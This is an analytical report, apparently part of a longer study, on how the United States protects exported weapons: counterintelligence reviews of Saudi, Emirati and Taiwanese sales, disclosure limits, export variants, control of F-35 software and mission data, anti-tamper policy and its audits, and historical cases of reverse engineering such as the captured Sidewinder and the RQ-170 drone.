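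In *The Saudi F-35 Gambit*, a report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Kasapoğlu argues that Saudi Arabia's ties with China are a reason to sell it the F-35. In his view, Riyadh turns to Beijing whenever Washington withholds something the Saudis consider vital. His main example is from the 1980s, when the United States would not supply Pershing ballistic missiles and the Saudis bought Chinese DF-3 missiles instead. An air force that flies the F-35 would depend on American support for decades, so a sale would tie the kingdom to the United States and make a Chinese alternative less attractive. He also thinks the kingdom's ties with China were probably a key reason for Trump's decision.

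Saudi Arabia's closeness to China therefore supports both sides. The DIA analysts treated it as a way the technology might escape, while Kasapoğlu treats it as a relationship the sale could weaken. To choose between these views, officials would have to predict how Riyadh would behave with and without the jets.

The history is more mixed than Kasapoğlu's conclusion suggests. Washington also agreed in the 1980s to supply the Saudis with F-15 fighters and airborne radar aircraft, and they bought the Chinese missiles anyway. Saudi Arabia has since become the largest customer for American arms, according to Reuters, while China has sold it more capable missiles and helped it make its own. Large American sales have evidently not stopped it from dealing with China. China also restricts exports of the J-20, the stealth fighter it presents as its answer to the F-35, so Riyadh may have no comparable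 aircraft to buy instead. Kasapoğlu acknowledges the restriction but thinks Beijing could drop it to win a strategic victory over the United States.

Money is the other consideration. In 2025 the United States agreed to sell Saudi Arabia arms worth nearly $142 billion. During the crown prince's visit that November, the two governments also announced almost $1 trillion in Saudi investment in the United States, according to Semafor's *Saudi defense minister visits Washington to lobby for F-35s*. No public document shows that the investment secured the aircraft, and the Saudis did not get the broader security agreement they had hoped for. But the same leaders discussed the sale and the investment in the same talks, and it would be surprising if neither affected the other.

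### The Emirati sale that stalled

The UAE got further through the formal process than Saudi Arabia has. Washington agreed to sell the UAE F-35s after the country normalised relations with Israel in 2020. On 9 November that year the Pentagon notified Congress of a proposed sale of 50 aircraft for $10.4 billion. According to the notice in the Congressional Record, the sale would "alter the regional military balance". The notice also contained the standard finding that the UAE could protect the technology.

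The UAE never received the aircraft. Ynet reports that Washington later reviewed the sale as Emirati military, intelligence and technology ties with China grew, and that the process stalled. Kasapoğlu writes that Washington shut the UAE out because it feared Chinese espionage through the country's Huawei 5G networks, but he mentions this as background and cites no official statement. Charles Wald, a retired general, also said the US had refused the sale because of China.

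The Emirati account was different. In December 2021 an Emirati official told reporters that the country would suspend the talks, citing technical requirements, restrictions on how it could use the aircraft, and cost. The two accounts may be compatible. Concern about espionage could have led Washington to require changes to Emirati networks and limits on how the jets could operate, and the UAE could have decided, after the resulting delay, that the terms were not worth accepting. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter, because neither government has published the terms.

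The finding of November 2020 did not prevent any of this. Either Emirati ties with China became more worrying after the notice, or the Biden administration, which took office ten weeks later, took a stricter view of ties that its predecessor had accepted. Both may be true. The Emirati case is therefore weak evidence of how much weight a formal finding of adequate protection deserves, but it does show that a sale can still fail after Congress has received one. Delivery of the Saudi sale is years away, and a later administration could review it too.

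Nor did the concern about China cover every technology. The UAE has since gained easier access to advanced American AI chips.

### Arms for Taiwan

Taiwan is the clearest case of a recipient with a proven espionage problem. Its courts have repeatedly convicted serving and retired officers of spying for China. The best-known is Lo Hsien-che, a major general who had headed the army's communications and electronic information office. A military court sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2011. The National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, counted 64 people prosecuted for spying for China in 2024, up from 48 in 2023 and 10 in 2022. Many of them were current or former members of the armed forces.

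Espionage did not stop American arms sales to Taiwan, though it may have affected their details. In September 2011, about two months after Lo's sentence, the Obama administration notified Congress of a package worth about $5.9 billion, most of it to fit Taiwan's older F-16 fighters with modern radar and other equipment. In 2019 the Trump administration approved the sale of 66 new F-16s for about $8 billion, and in December 2025 the State Department approved further arms worth about $11 billion.

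One reason is that the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for the United States to make available the arms Taiwan needs to maintain a sufficient capacity for self-defence, as decided by the president and Congress. No comparable law commits Washington to arm Saudi Arabia or the UAE. Another reason is that Taiwan needs the weapons against the country that is spying on it. Withholding them because Chinese intelligence might learn about them would give China a larger advantage than most stolen manuals could.

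The number of prosecutions is also hard to interpret. It may have risen because China recruited more people, because Taiwan became better at catching them, or both. A partner that catches spies and convicts them publicly may be protecting secrets better than one that never reports a case, so judging partners by their number of convictions could punish the wrong countries.

The United States has still held back some aircraft from Taiwan. In 2011 it agreed to upgrade Taiwan's old F-16s but did not sell it the new ones it had asked for, and it has never agreed to sell it the F-35. Espionage is a plausible reason for caution with the F-35, but Beijing would also react strongly to a sale, the aircraft is expensive, and Chinese missiles could destroy the runways it needs. The deliberations are not public, so nobody outside government can say how much each reason counted.

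### How much do the warnings count?

Two episodes suggest that counterintelligence findings sometimes decide these cases. The Emirati sale stalled amid concern about China, and the United States removed Turkey, a NATO member, from the F-35 programme after it bought a Russian air-defence system. The House Democrats cited Turkey's removal as the precedent for treating Saudi Arabia strictly.

In the Saudi case, by contrast, a DIA warning did not stop the US from approving the sale. The president announced the sale within days of the first press report of the warning, and the State Department approved it the day after the second. This timing does not show that the government gave the warning little thought. Officials who oppose a sale have most reason to talk to reporters when a decision is near, so a leak just before an approval would be likely even if the government had considered the warning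 for months.

The two Gulf states raised similar concerns about Huawei equipment and military ties with Beijing, but the results so far have differed, mostly for political reasons. The Biden administration had explored selling F-35s to Saudi Arabia as part of a deal in which Riyadh would normalise relations with Israel, but that effort stalled. Trump went ahead without normalisation, and by the time the State Department approved the sale, the kingdom was being drawn into a war with Iran. In both cases American leaders used the aircraft to get something from the buyer or to strengthen a relationship, and those aims competed with the security findings.

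Opposition to the sale also has causes other than espionage. In *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale*, Morganbesser (2026) expected the sale to meet resistance in Congress. Some of that resistance concerns Israel, the only country in the Middle East with the F-35. American law protects Israel's military advantage over its neighbours. Reuters also mentioned lingering anger over the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018. Lawmakers and their aides have pressed the administration about the intelligence warnings too, according to Ynet. If Congress did block the sale, it would be hard to tell which objection had decided the vote.

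The policy allowed such trade-offs from early on. According to the CIA memorandum, a 1971 presidential directive let the State and Defense Departments jointly waive the protection requirement in exceptional cases if they found that the expected advantage to the United States outweighed the risk of compromise. The committee handled 353 requests for exceptions of all kinds between 1970 and 1974, with a peak of 93 in 1973. The Secretary of Defense or the deputy approved 43 of them directly and told the committee afterwards. The memorandum does not record how many requests involved poor security, and the numbers are half a century old. But they show that exceptions were routine, and that the most senior officials were ready to grant them without waiting for the committee.

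The known cases probably understate the influence of counterintelligence. A proposed sale becomes news when a president announces it or when it reaches Congress, and by then senior officials already want it. If a disclosure officer turns down a request early because of a bad security survey, the buyer may never learn the reason. The Department of Defense directive requires the officer to record a concise summary of the analysis behind each refusal in a Pentagon database. Those entries could show how often concerns about espionage end a request before any politician takes an interest, but they are not public.

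## What is held back or kept under American control when a weapon is exported?

Even after the Pentagon approves a sale, the buyer seldom receives everything that American forces have. The official who authorises the disclosure sets the limits in a "delegation of disclosure authority letter" to the commands, agencies and contractors that will deal with the buyer. The 1992 Department of Defense directive gives a format for the letter. It states the highest classification the buyer may see, the categories of classified information, who may release them and to whom, and whether they may do so orally, visually or in documents. It then lists what officials may and may not release. For a complicated weapon, the directive recommends treating each major subsystem and its software separately.

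Officials can attach conditions to either list. For example, the directive allows them to phase releases over time, limit the forms in which they supply software, and release some items only as finished, tested assemblies.

Delivering in stages limits how much the buyer holds at any moment. A spy in the buyer's defence ministry cannot steal a document that is still in the United States, and American officials can watch how the buyer handles the first delivery before they send the next.

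The directive does not list the forms of software, but the main distinction is between source code, which programmers write and read, and compiled code, which machines run but people find hard to follow. An air force with only the compiled code can operate a radar, but it cannot easily change how the radar works or find out why it works that way, and neither can someone who steals the code from that air force.

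The buyer of a finished assembly can install and use it without receiving the loose components, drawings or test procedures that would help someone build another. The buyer also has to send the unit away for repair. A thief could still open it, so engineers also build protection into the unit.

These limits do not depend on the buyer's honesty or ability to keep secrets. When the buyer is a partly trusted ally, that gives them a great advantage over the promises in a security agreement.

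### Export variants

An export variant is a version of a weapon made for foreign buyers, with some capabilities removed or changed. The M1 Abrams tank is a well-known example. According to Stars and Stripes (2023), the United States has sold many versions of it abroad, but none with the classified technologies in its own tanks, such as armour and ammunition containing depleted uranium, an extremely hard and resistant metal.

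The American armour is not readily exportable even to major allies, according to *M1 Abrams Tanks In U.S. Inventory Have Armor Too Secret To Send*, from the defence news site TWZ. Poland, a NATO member, ordered Abrams that included some refurbished older turrets, and the US Army arranged for a contractor to fit them with an armour package approved for foreign sale. A proposed $1.68 billion sale to Australia included developing a unique armour package, according to the defence publisher Janes. How these packages compare with each other or with the American one is not public.

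When the United States promised Abrams tanks to Ukraine in 2023, the main danger was capture. Gustav Gressel of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the German broadcaster DW that Ukraine would get the same export variant as Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Russia captured at least one of the tanks and displayed it in Moscow in 2024. Its engineers could study the vehicle but not the American uranium armour, which the tank lacked.

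An export variant takes time to prepare. The US military had no spare battle-ready tanks to give Ukraine, so officials first planned to have new ones built. They later switched to older tanks because they expected this to save months. A government that foresees exports can design the variant in advance, and under the 1992 directive, officials are to plan for foreign buyers from the start of a weapon programme.

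This approach works only when the secret part can be separated from the rest of the weapon. Armour comes in packages that a factory can swap, much as an AI developer could host a smaller or older model abroad. The F-35 is harder to divide because its stealth depends on its shape and skin, and buyers would have little interest in an F-35 without stealth. The United States therefore relies more on controlling the aircraft's software, data and repairs.

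### Software and data that the seller keeps

Before a mission, an F-35 needs a data package that includes a description of the enemy's air defences. The aircraft's software uses the package to identify radars and other threats and to plot the route on which they are least likely to detect the jet. After the flight, crews download the sensor recordings, which analysts use to update the threat descriptions. Without current data the jet can still fly, but it is easier to find and shoot down, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*.

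A US Air Force unit programs and tests these mission data files at American facilities for eleven countries, including the United Kingdom, Japan, Israel and Poland. The customers pay the full cost, and American policy forbids them to conduct independent tests outside the continental United States. Britain asked for its own reprogramming laboratory and formally renewed the request in 2006, but the United States gave a final refusal in 2009, according to the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ. The Pentagon also said that year that it would not give any partner the aircraft's source code.

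The buyer still receives the finished file, so a spy at its air base might copy it and learn what the United States knows about a rival's radars. But a file goes out of date as the rival changes its equipment. Keeping the laboratory in the United States protects the knowledge of how to make new files, which stays useful for longer.

Repairs are restricted in a similar way. Many of the F-35's components, especially boxes of critical electronics, are sealed because of export controls. When one fails, the operator has to send it to a designated facility, and its engineers never learn how to repair it. Lockheed Martin also keeps key data rights, which give it some control over what maintenance others may do.

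Israel negotiated an exception that lets it operate its F-35s outside the American logistics network, install its own software and carry out the most thorough level of maintenance itself, though it still needs spare parts from abroad. TWZ described Israel as the only operator to have obtained such terms. A buyer with enough influence in Washington can therefore negotiate looser restrictions.

### Encryption withheld until the buyer signs

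American policy requires a buyer to sign a special agreement before it physically receives American communications security equipment, such as the devices that encrypt military radio traffic. India signed a general security agreement with the United States in 2002, after 15 years of talks, but had not accepted the separate agreement on communications when it bought P-8I patrol aircraft and C-130J transports. The United States therefore sold it the aircraft with only commercial-grade communications systems, and India supplied most of the communications equipment itself. *The U.S.-India Defense Relationship* (Rosen and Jackson, 2017), a study for the research organisation CNA, examines the legal reasons for this and India's objections.

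India's P-8Is lacked secure voice radio and the data links through which American and allied forces share the positions of ships and aircraft, so in exercises with the US Navy the Indian crews could not join the secure voice networks or see the positions the other forces were sharing. P.K. Ghosh, a retired Indian naval officer, played down the loss. He said the Indian air force had concluded that going without the equipment would probably make its aircraft work less well with American forces but not reduce what they could otherwise do.

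India hesitated mainly because it feared losing its independence in foreign policy. Some Indian officials and analysts also feared that a shared system could reveal the location of Indian forces to Pakistan, another American partner. Rosen and Jackson replied that the United States can adjust its data feeds so that neither country sees the other's information. India would have to trust the American operators to do this, and the critics doubted their good faith.

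The United States and India signed the agreement in September 2018 (Garamone 2018). According to The Hindu, it is valid for ten years and allows the transfer of encrypted communications equipment for American-made aircraft. The text is confidential, but an Indian official said that it guaranteed India full access to the equipment without disruption and barred the transfer of Indian data to others without India's consent. India had used the delay to win promises from the United States. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency later gave notice of a proposed sale of six more P-8I aircraft, including eight military data-link radios, for an estimated $2.42 billion.

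Encryption equipment is a special case because the buyer's devices may connect to American networks, so a loss in one country could expose American messages as well as the buyer's. Under the 1992 directive, a separate committee on communications security decides on disclosures of such equipment and does not need the approval of the National Disclosure Policy Committee.

Taiwan chose to go without some of this equipment. It bought a command network called Po Sheng with American help but decided not to add American encryption devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*, a history of arms sales written for Congress. This made it harder for the two militaries to work together in a crisis. But it also meant that the devices were not in the network when Major General Lo Hsien-che, who was convicted of spying for China in 2011, compromised it along with other systems.

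### A sale with delayed delivery

In 2000 the Clinton administration agreed to sell Taiwan the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that homes in on targets beyond the pilot's sight. The Department of Defense's *Proposed Foreign Military Sale to the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office* (2000) describes a request for 200 missiles, with launchers, training and support, for an estimated $150 million. The missiles were to stay in storage on American territory until China acquired a comparable Russian missile or threatened to attack.

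The Arms Control Association's *Three Asian Countries to Get U.S. Missiles* explains that American policy was not to be the first to introduce such missiles into a region. That policy, rather than espionage, was the stated reason. Singapore and Thailand accepted the same condition. Japan and South Korea already had the missile, because Washington classified them as a different region.

Press reports in July 2002 described Chinese fighters test-firing the Russian missile, and the Bush administration authorised delivery to Taiwan by the end of that year. It then released the missiles for Singapore and Thailand too, although China had not deployed its own missiles in their region. The administration argued that China could move them there and that Russia had offered the same missile to Malaysia. Officials had some freedom to decide when their own condition was met.

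Taiwan received its first missiles by November 2003. The manufacturer had not planned to finish producing them until that autumn, so they may have spent little or no time in storage. Taiwan bought 120 of the 200 missiles it could have bought.

Delayed delivery keeps the whole weapon away from the buyer's spies and still commits the seller to supply it, but the buyer risks getting it too late. The United States would have released the missiles it was holding for Taiwan if China had threatened to attack. By then, ships and aircraft might have had trouble reaching the island, and Taiwanese pilots would have had little experience with the missiles.

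### American equipment on allied soil

The United States can also place a weapon in an ally's country without giving it to the ally, which is the closest military precedent for hosting AI models and data centres there.

American nuclear bombs in Europe are the longest-running example of weapons kept under American control. Under NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, the host country provides aircraft and pilots that could deliver the bombs in a war. American troops guard the bombs, and the host's forces help protect the base around them. The bombs would leave American custody only shortly before an approved use, according to TWZ.

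American law did not allow the government to hand nuclear weapons to another state, but early American custody of the weapons at NATO bases was weaker in practice than on paper. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases and found allied fighters on alert with American nuclear bombs already attached. In some places the only visible American control was a young sentry with a rifle, and the visitors doubted whether one sentry could stop an allied pilot from taking off.

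Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who went on the tour, pressed for a technical solution. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries. Nobody can arm a locked weapon without a code, which the Americans hold. After that, control over use no longer depended on one soldier's ability to resist, although the lock could not stop someone from seizing the bomb.

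The host also controls much of what a guarded site depends on. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, Turkish authorities cut off outside electricity for several days to Incirlik, an air base used by American forces. Independent analysts have long believed that the base holds American nuclear bombs. Police also arrested its Turkish commander on suspicion of involvement in the coup. There is no public sign that anyone threatened the bombs. The Americans still had physical custody, but they had to run the base on generators in a country whose government was unsure which of its own officers were loyal.

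Iran is a worse precedent. In the 1970s the CIA ran two listening posts in northern Iran, near Behshahr and Kabkan, which picked up signals from Soviet missile tests. After the revolution of February 1979, armed Iranians briefly held the American staff at Kabkan, and the United States had to give up both sites. Months later the United States signed SALT II, a treaty to limit Soviet and American nuclear weapons, and losing the posts made it harder to assure the Senate that it could check Soviet compliance. Washington later replaced part of the coverage with posts run jointly with China.

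A code that disabled the equipment would not have saved the posts, because their value came from being close to the Soviet test range. Such a code would not have restored Incirlik's electricity either. A lock or a guard can stop a host from using what is on its territory, but cannot keep a site running when the host withdraws its cooperation.

### What the ally gives up

An ally that accepts these terms depends on the seller for as long as it uses the weapon. This can discourage it from passing technology to a rival, because its own forces would lose support. But the seller could also use this dependence to force a loyal ally to change an unrelated policy. Few buyers discussed this danger openly until March 2025, when the United States abruptly suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine.

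Newspapers and broadcasters in several European countries then ran stories about a "kill switch" that would let Washington disable an ally's F-35s remotely. The Belgian chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible. The Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the aircraft by interfering with its electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no one's consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, referred journalists to both statements. On 18 March the Pentagon office that runs the programme issued its own denial, which Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch* reproduces. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the denial came after two allies said publicly that they were reconsidering their future fighter needs.

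TWZ found no evidence of a hidden switch in the jet, and none has become public. The denials came from the seller, the manufacturer and governments that had already chosen the jet, all of which had an interest in calming the public. A foreign air force without the source code also has limited ability to check for itself. Still, a hidden switch would be a strange risk for Washington, since its discovery could ruin future sales and a rival might learn to use it.

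TWZ argued that the United States does not need a kill switch to ground exported F-35s. If it stopped supplying parts, mission data and access to the logistics network, the jets would soon lose much of their value and then stop flying. When the United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019, Turkey could not collect aircraft it had paid for, and its companies lost their place in the supply chain. The programme office has promised all users "full functionality and support", but this protects them only as long as the American government chooses to keep the promise.

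It is uncertain how quickly cutting off American support would disable a weapon. Iran lost that support for its F-14s in 1979 and kept some of them flying for more than four decades by taking parts from other aircraft and smuggling or making spares. TWZ argues that the F-35 would fail much sooner, because its components are more complex and its stealth skin needs special facilities. Even the US military, with full access, has struggled to find enough spare parts for its F-35s.

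Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, ordered a review of his country's F-35 purchase, and Portugal's defence minister voiced similar doubts, according to Gizmodo. Fortune (2025) linked the European hesitation to the Trump administration's stance on the war in Ukraine. Britain, Japan and Italy were already developing an alternative stealth fighter together, and France, Germany and Spain had a rival project. Turkey pushed ahead with its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, after its removal from the F-35 programme.

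Reducing dependence is slow and expensive. Justin Bronk, an air-power specialist at the think tank RUSI, estimated that building a credible British force without the F-35 would take a decade and vast investment. He also argued that mission data was not the main problem for a country that also relied on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions. Switzerland's defence department said that full independence would require developing every system and component at home, which it considered unrealistic.

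Buyers of non-American weapons can also become dependent on their supplier. India scrambled to find spare parts for its Russian-made equipment after the Soviet Union collapsed, and it began to buy from more countries, including the United States. A supplier that holds back a great deal may therefore push a partly trusted ally to buy from several countries, possibly including the rival that the restrictions were meant to keep out.

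## How are exported weapons protected against reverse engineering, and how well does it work?

Even if a buyer never receives the source code and sends broken units back to the factory, its engineers, or a rival's agents with access to the hangar, can open the weapon and try to work out how it functions. This reverse engineering may help a rival copy the weapon or defeat it. Defeating it takes less industrial skill than copying it and can do just as much harm. Anti-tamper is engineering meant to deter, slow or reveal such attempts.

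In 1999 the Pentagon's acquisition chief ordered the military services to use anti-tamper techniques on weapons with critical technologies. The department wanted to develop and sell more weapons with foreign partners, but it had reported that more and more countries could reverse-engineer American equipment. GAO's audit of the policy's first years, *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), gave two examples of the techniques. Software encryption scrambles a program's instructions so that they can't be understood until they are deciphered. A thin opaque coating on electronic components makes them hard to extract or dissect without great damage. A weapon can have both, so that an attacker who overcomes one still faces the other. GAO added that such techniques "will not prevent exploitation" and are intended only to delay or discourage it.

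### The rules in force

Anti-tamper policy rested on memoranda for 16 years, until the Department of Defense's formal directive, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), replaced them in September 2015. The directive was last amended in December 2020, when responsibility for it passed to the research and engineering chief, and that version was still in the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, in mid-2026. The list also shows that the department reissued its directive on disclosing classified military information in November 2023. Only people with a department certificate can open the new edition, so the 1992 text remains the public's main guide to those rules.

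The US anti-tamper directive is meant to deter, impede, detect and respond to attempts to exploit a weapon's critical technology, though it does not define these terms. After someone has tampered with a weapon, the Pentagon's policy chief is responsible for changing the department's international policy where appropriate. An incident in one country can therefore affect what that country receives next.

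Detecting tampering is especially useful with a partly trusted ally, because its government may not know that one of its own officers has opened a sealed unit.

The directive covers government-to-government sales, sales by companies, surplus equipment and joint development programmes. It also covers weapons that only American forces use, since these can be lost in combat. Under a 2005 rule, DSCA's *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance*, the United States reserves the right to build anti-tamper protection into the weapons it sells, and every offer to sell equipment includes a note informing the buyer of this.

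### Deciding what needs protection

Protecting every part of a weapon is not feasible, so officials first identify its critical program information. The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) currently defines this as the elements of an American capability that give US forces a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine "U.S. military preeminence". These may be software algorithms or particular pieces of hardware, in the weapon itself or in its training or maintenance equipment. The 2008 definition, reproduced in a presentation published by the defence industry association NDIA, was more explicit and included anything that would enable an adversary to "defeat, counter, copy, or reverse engineer" the technology.

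Much sensitive information does not count as critical program information. *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, training material from the Defense Acquisition University, excludes target locations, logistics data, known weaknesses and unmodified commercial products. Some of this may be secret and need other kinds of protection.

Officials then assess the risk to each critical item. The 2015 instruction on critical program information defines three things they must consider:

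- The consequence of compromise is the harm to American military advantage, together with the time and resources needed to regain it.
- Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will obtain the weapon, which depends mainly on where and how forces use it.
- The threat is a foreign adversary's interest and skill in obtaining the critical information.

Exporting a weapon usually increases its exposure, because more copies exist and the buyer's forces guard them. The consequence of losing it is much the same whoever the buyer is. This assessment resembles the test of unreasonable risk in the disclosure rules, but here the result determines how strongly engineers must protect the weapon, whereas in the disclosure process it can stop the sale.

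Intelligence agencies contribute assessments that quantify the risk for each country. They consider the country's technical competence, its interest in the technology, its ability to absorb it, the risk of diversion, and how well the technology is protected.

The military service that runs a weapon programme decides what protection the weapon needs, then designs and tests that protection. Evaluators from outside the programme check the result. The Air Force, which manages anti-tamper for the whole Defense Department, assesses the plan and advises the official who approves each stage of the programme. The National Security Agency confirms that any encryption is as strong as the rest of the protection. Before a weapon is exported, the Air Force, together with the department's policy chief and the service concerned, must confirm that it meets the requirements.

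In *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* (2023), Randy Woods, then the Pentagon's director for anti-tamper, described a final review in which experts examine the finished design and report on the remaining risk. The programme uses their report when deciding whether to accept that risk, so officials can knowingly approve a weapon whose protection is imperfect.

Officials review what is critical in each weapon during development, but the stealth reviewers or the State and Commerce Departments may add to the list after a foreign country asks to buy it. Woods also pointed out that approving a weapon for American forces and approving its sale to a partner belong to different chains of command. The official who approves it for American forces focuses on cost, schedule and performance, while a sale is a foreign policy and national security decision.

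### Two audits of the early policy

GAO audited the policy twice for the Senate Armed Services Committee. For its 2004 report, it gathered information in 2003 from 17 weapon programmes, 12 of which said they had critical technologies, and studied six in depth. The 2008 follow-up, *Defense Acquisitions*, drew on interviews with 14 programme offices, including detailed interviews with seven. Both audits examined how officials applied the policy, but neither tested whether the protection would prevent reverse engineering.

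In 2004, GAO found that officials sometimes disagreed about which technologies in the same weapon were critical. One programme manager listed 400 critical technologies in a single system, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another manager counted an entire system as one critical technology, and the agency divided it into about 15. In a third case, two services used the same critical technology, but only one protected it. Both systems were eventually protected, but until then a rival could have learned the protected weapon's secrets by studying the other one.

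By 2008 the services were also defining critical program information differently. The Army counted only state-of-the-art technologies, while the Navy counted software and put hardware in a separate category. One programme office told GAO that it had identified critical items in its system, while the office for a similar system in another service had found none and planned no protection.

Nobody could notice all such differences. In 2004 the Air Force office in charge had two full-time staff and did not know which programmes had identified critical technologies or protected them. The Pentagon had tried to collect this information in 2001, but some programmes did not reply and nobody checked the answers of those that did. By 2008 the Navy was building a Pentagon-wide database. The Army supplied information to it, but the Air Force did not yet, and the Missile Defense Agency said its information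 was too highly classified for the system.

Programme managers also had to pay for protection out of budgets that seldom allowed for it. One told GAO that protection had raised unit costs by an estimated 10 percent, and another said the programme needed 10 percent more money before protection work could start. Managers of a third programme approved only part of their contractor's $35 million proposal, spent $12.5 million and attributed part of a six-month delay to protection. Managers of a fourth estimated that they would need $87 million and perhaps five years to protect two technologies adequately, and planned to do so only if the weapon was approved for export.

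Costs and delays tended to be greatest when engineers added protection to a finished design. In one programme, a general-purpose protective coating made the system malfunction. A national laboratory then suggested a remedy that melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a new coating and other methods that worked.

Another programme needed an anti-tamper technique that researchers were still developing, so it got permission to have American personnel keep the equipment in a locked room whenever it was used abroad. Pentagon officials told GAO that such physical security can be less reliable than anti-tamper protection.

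Four of the five programmes with experience of deciding how much protection was enough told GAO in 2008 that they had also found this difficult. Intelligence reports sometimes contradicted one another about which countries could reverse-engineer a technology, and the Defense Intelligence Agency group that prepared threat assessments could not complete any for about six months in 2006. Underestimating the threat leaves the technology exposed, while overestimating it wastes money on unnecessary protection.

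### What has changed since 2008

All five of GAO's 2004 recommendations were still open in 2008. The Pentagon then rejected GAO's main new recommendation, for department-wide direction on anti-tamper, because it was already revising a broader instruction on critical information. It issued that instruction in July 2008. According to the Federation of American Scientists note *Protecting “Critical Program Information” Within DoD*, the instruction required the Pentagon's inspector general to develop regular inspections and publish a yearly report. The 2015 instruction that replaced it does not include these requirements.

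In other respects, the 2015 rules respond to GAO's criticisms. They require different programmes to give similar technology the same level of protection, and every service to enter its critical items in a shared database. The Air Force must analyse protection across the department. The DoD Executive Agent for Anti-Tamper, the Air Force office that manages the policy, has since published new technical guidance and was running courses on it in 2025. The Department of War still listed the instruction as current in 2026.

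The disagreement over what is critical has lasted longer. Woods reported in 2023 that more than 100 Pentagon documents used the term "critical program information", some with the 2008 definition and some with their own. An earlier Pentagon presentation repeated a complaint from NDIA that identification of this information was "often not accurate, consistent, or repeatable". So GAO's first finding was still largely true almost two decades later, despite the new rules. GAO does not appear to have published another audit devoted to anti-tamper since 2008, so nobody outside the department has reported on how well the database works.

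GAO reported in June 2026 that the members of the stealth committee now also review requests involving anti-tamper and defensive systems, which used to go to separate committees. By 2004, the committee that reviewed stealth exports had told two programme managers to reconsider their declarations that their systems contained no critical technologies, and one of them was adding protection as a condition of export. But the committee could catch such mistakes only when an export involved stealth, which was already a reason to combine the reviews. The same reviewers now see more kinds of request, though they still have no reason to look at a weapon until someone asks to buy it.

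### What rivals have learned from real weapons

One of the best-known copies is the Soviet version of the Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking air-to-air missile. The United States supplied Sidewinders to Taiwan, whose pilots fired them at Chinese fighters in September 1958. One lodged in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it. China gave the missile to the Soviet Union, though only after some delay, according to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs. Soviet engineers copied it as the K-13, which entered service around 1960.

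Soviet engineers took about two years to copy the captured Sidewinder, and they learned more from it than how to build one weapon. Gennady Sokolovsky, a Soviet missile engineer, later compared it to a university course in building missiles. Taiwan's pilots had used the missile as intended, with no betrayal or carelessness on Taiwan's part, and no security agreement could have prevented the loss.

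In 1967, a West German air force pilot helped Soviet agents steal another Sidewinder from Neuburg air base in West Germany. They moved it across the base in a wheelbarrow, took it away by car and sent it to Moscow as air freight. It is unclear what Soviet engineers learned from it, since they already had a copy of an earlier missile. But the theft shows what can happen when weapons are exported to a partly trusted ally.

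Iran copied weapons it had bought legally. Under the Shah it acquired American TOW anti-tank missiles and HAWK air-defence missiles. Open sales ended with the revolution, although in 1985 and 1986 the United States secretly sold Iran about 2,000 more TOWs and some HAWK parts, partly through Israel, in the Iran-Contra affair. From the late 1980s Iran produced its own version of the TOW, the Toophan, and in 2010 it presented the Mersad, an air-defence system based on the HAWK. Iran had complete weapons, manuals and trained crews, yet copying the missiles took from one to several decades. Some of that delay came from the revolution, the war with Iraq and sanctions, so the delay is weak evidence of how hard the missiles were to copy. The original purchases also lasted a long time. The Open Source Munitions Portal, which catalogues images of weapon remains, includes a piece of an American-made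 HAWK manufactured before 1974, which its analysts consider consistent with a recorded export to Iran in 1972.

The Sidewinder, TOW and HAWK cases began before the 1999 policy, so they are evidence of what rivals can do with weapons that were not designed to resist reverse engineering, but not of how well modern anti-tamper works.

### The drone in Iran and the helicopter in Pakistan

In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 stealth reconnaissance drone and showed it largely intact on television. Iran said it had taken control of the drone, while American officials blamed a malfunction. President Obama asked for it back and Iran refused. The United States had never sold the RQ-170, so the loss did not involve an ally.

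Iran showed what it called a copy in May 2014, about two and a half years after the capture. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had crossed its border from Syria, and Israeli officials said the design was based on the RQ-170. Within about six years, Iran had evidently turned the captured shape into an aircraft it could fly on real missions. It is much less certain whether Iran also reproduced the drone's sensors, software or radar-absorbing materials, which would be more valuable to a rival than the shape. If Iran copied only the shape, the protections on the other parts may have worked, or Iranian industry may have been unable to make those parts even with full knowledge of them.

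Another case from the same year involved an ally, Pakistan. During the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, an American helicopter with unusual stealth features crashed there. The raiders destroyed most of it, but the tail survived. Pakistan returned the wreckage later that month. In August, American officials told reporters that Pakistan had first let Chinese engineers photograph the tail and take samples of its skin, which Pakistan denied. No proof has become public. If the story is true, China got what it wanted from access lasting only days, and returning the wreckage did not undo the loss.

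### A Chinese missile in an Indian field

China has the same problem as the United States. In May 2025, during a brief conflict with India, Pakistani aircraft fired PL-15E air-to-air missiles that China had sold to Pakistan. At least one came down largely intact in the Indian state of Punjab, and the Indian air force showed remains of the missile type at a press briefing within days. Pakistan lost the missile by firing it, much as Taiwan had lost the Sidewinder.

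Indian press reports have described engineers studying the missile for ideas that could improve India's own missiles, but the Indian government has published no detailed findings. The "E" in the missile's name marks it as an export variant, with an advertised range of 145 kilometres. Analysts believe the version in Chinese service can fly more than 200. India may therefore learn a good deal about Chinese radar seekers and electronics without learning exactly what the Chinese air force's own missiles can do. Keeping the stronger version at home may have been China's best protection.

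### Weapons recovered in the war with Iran

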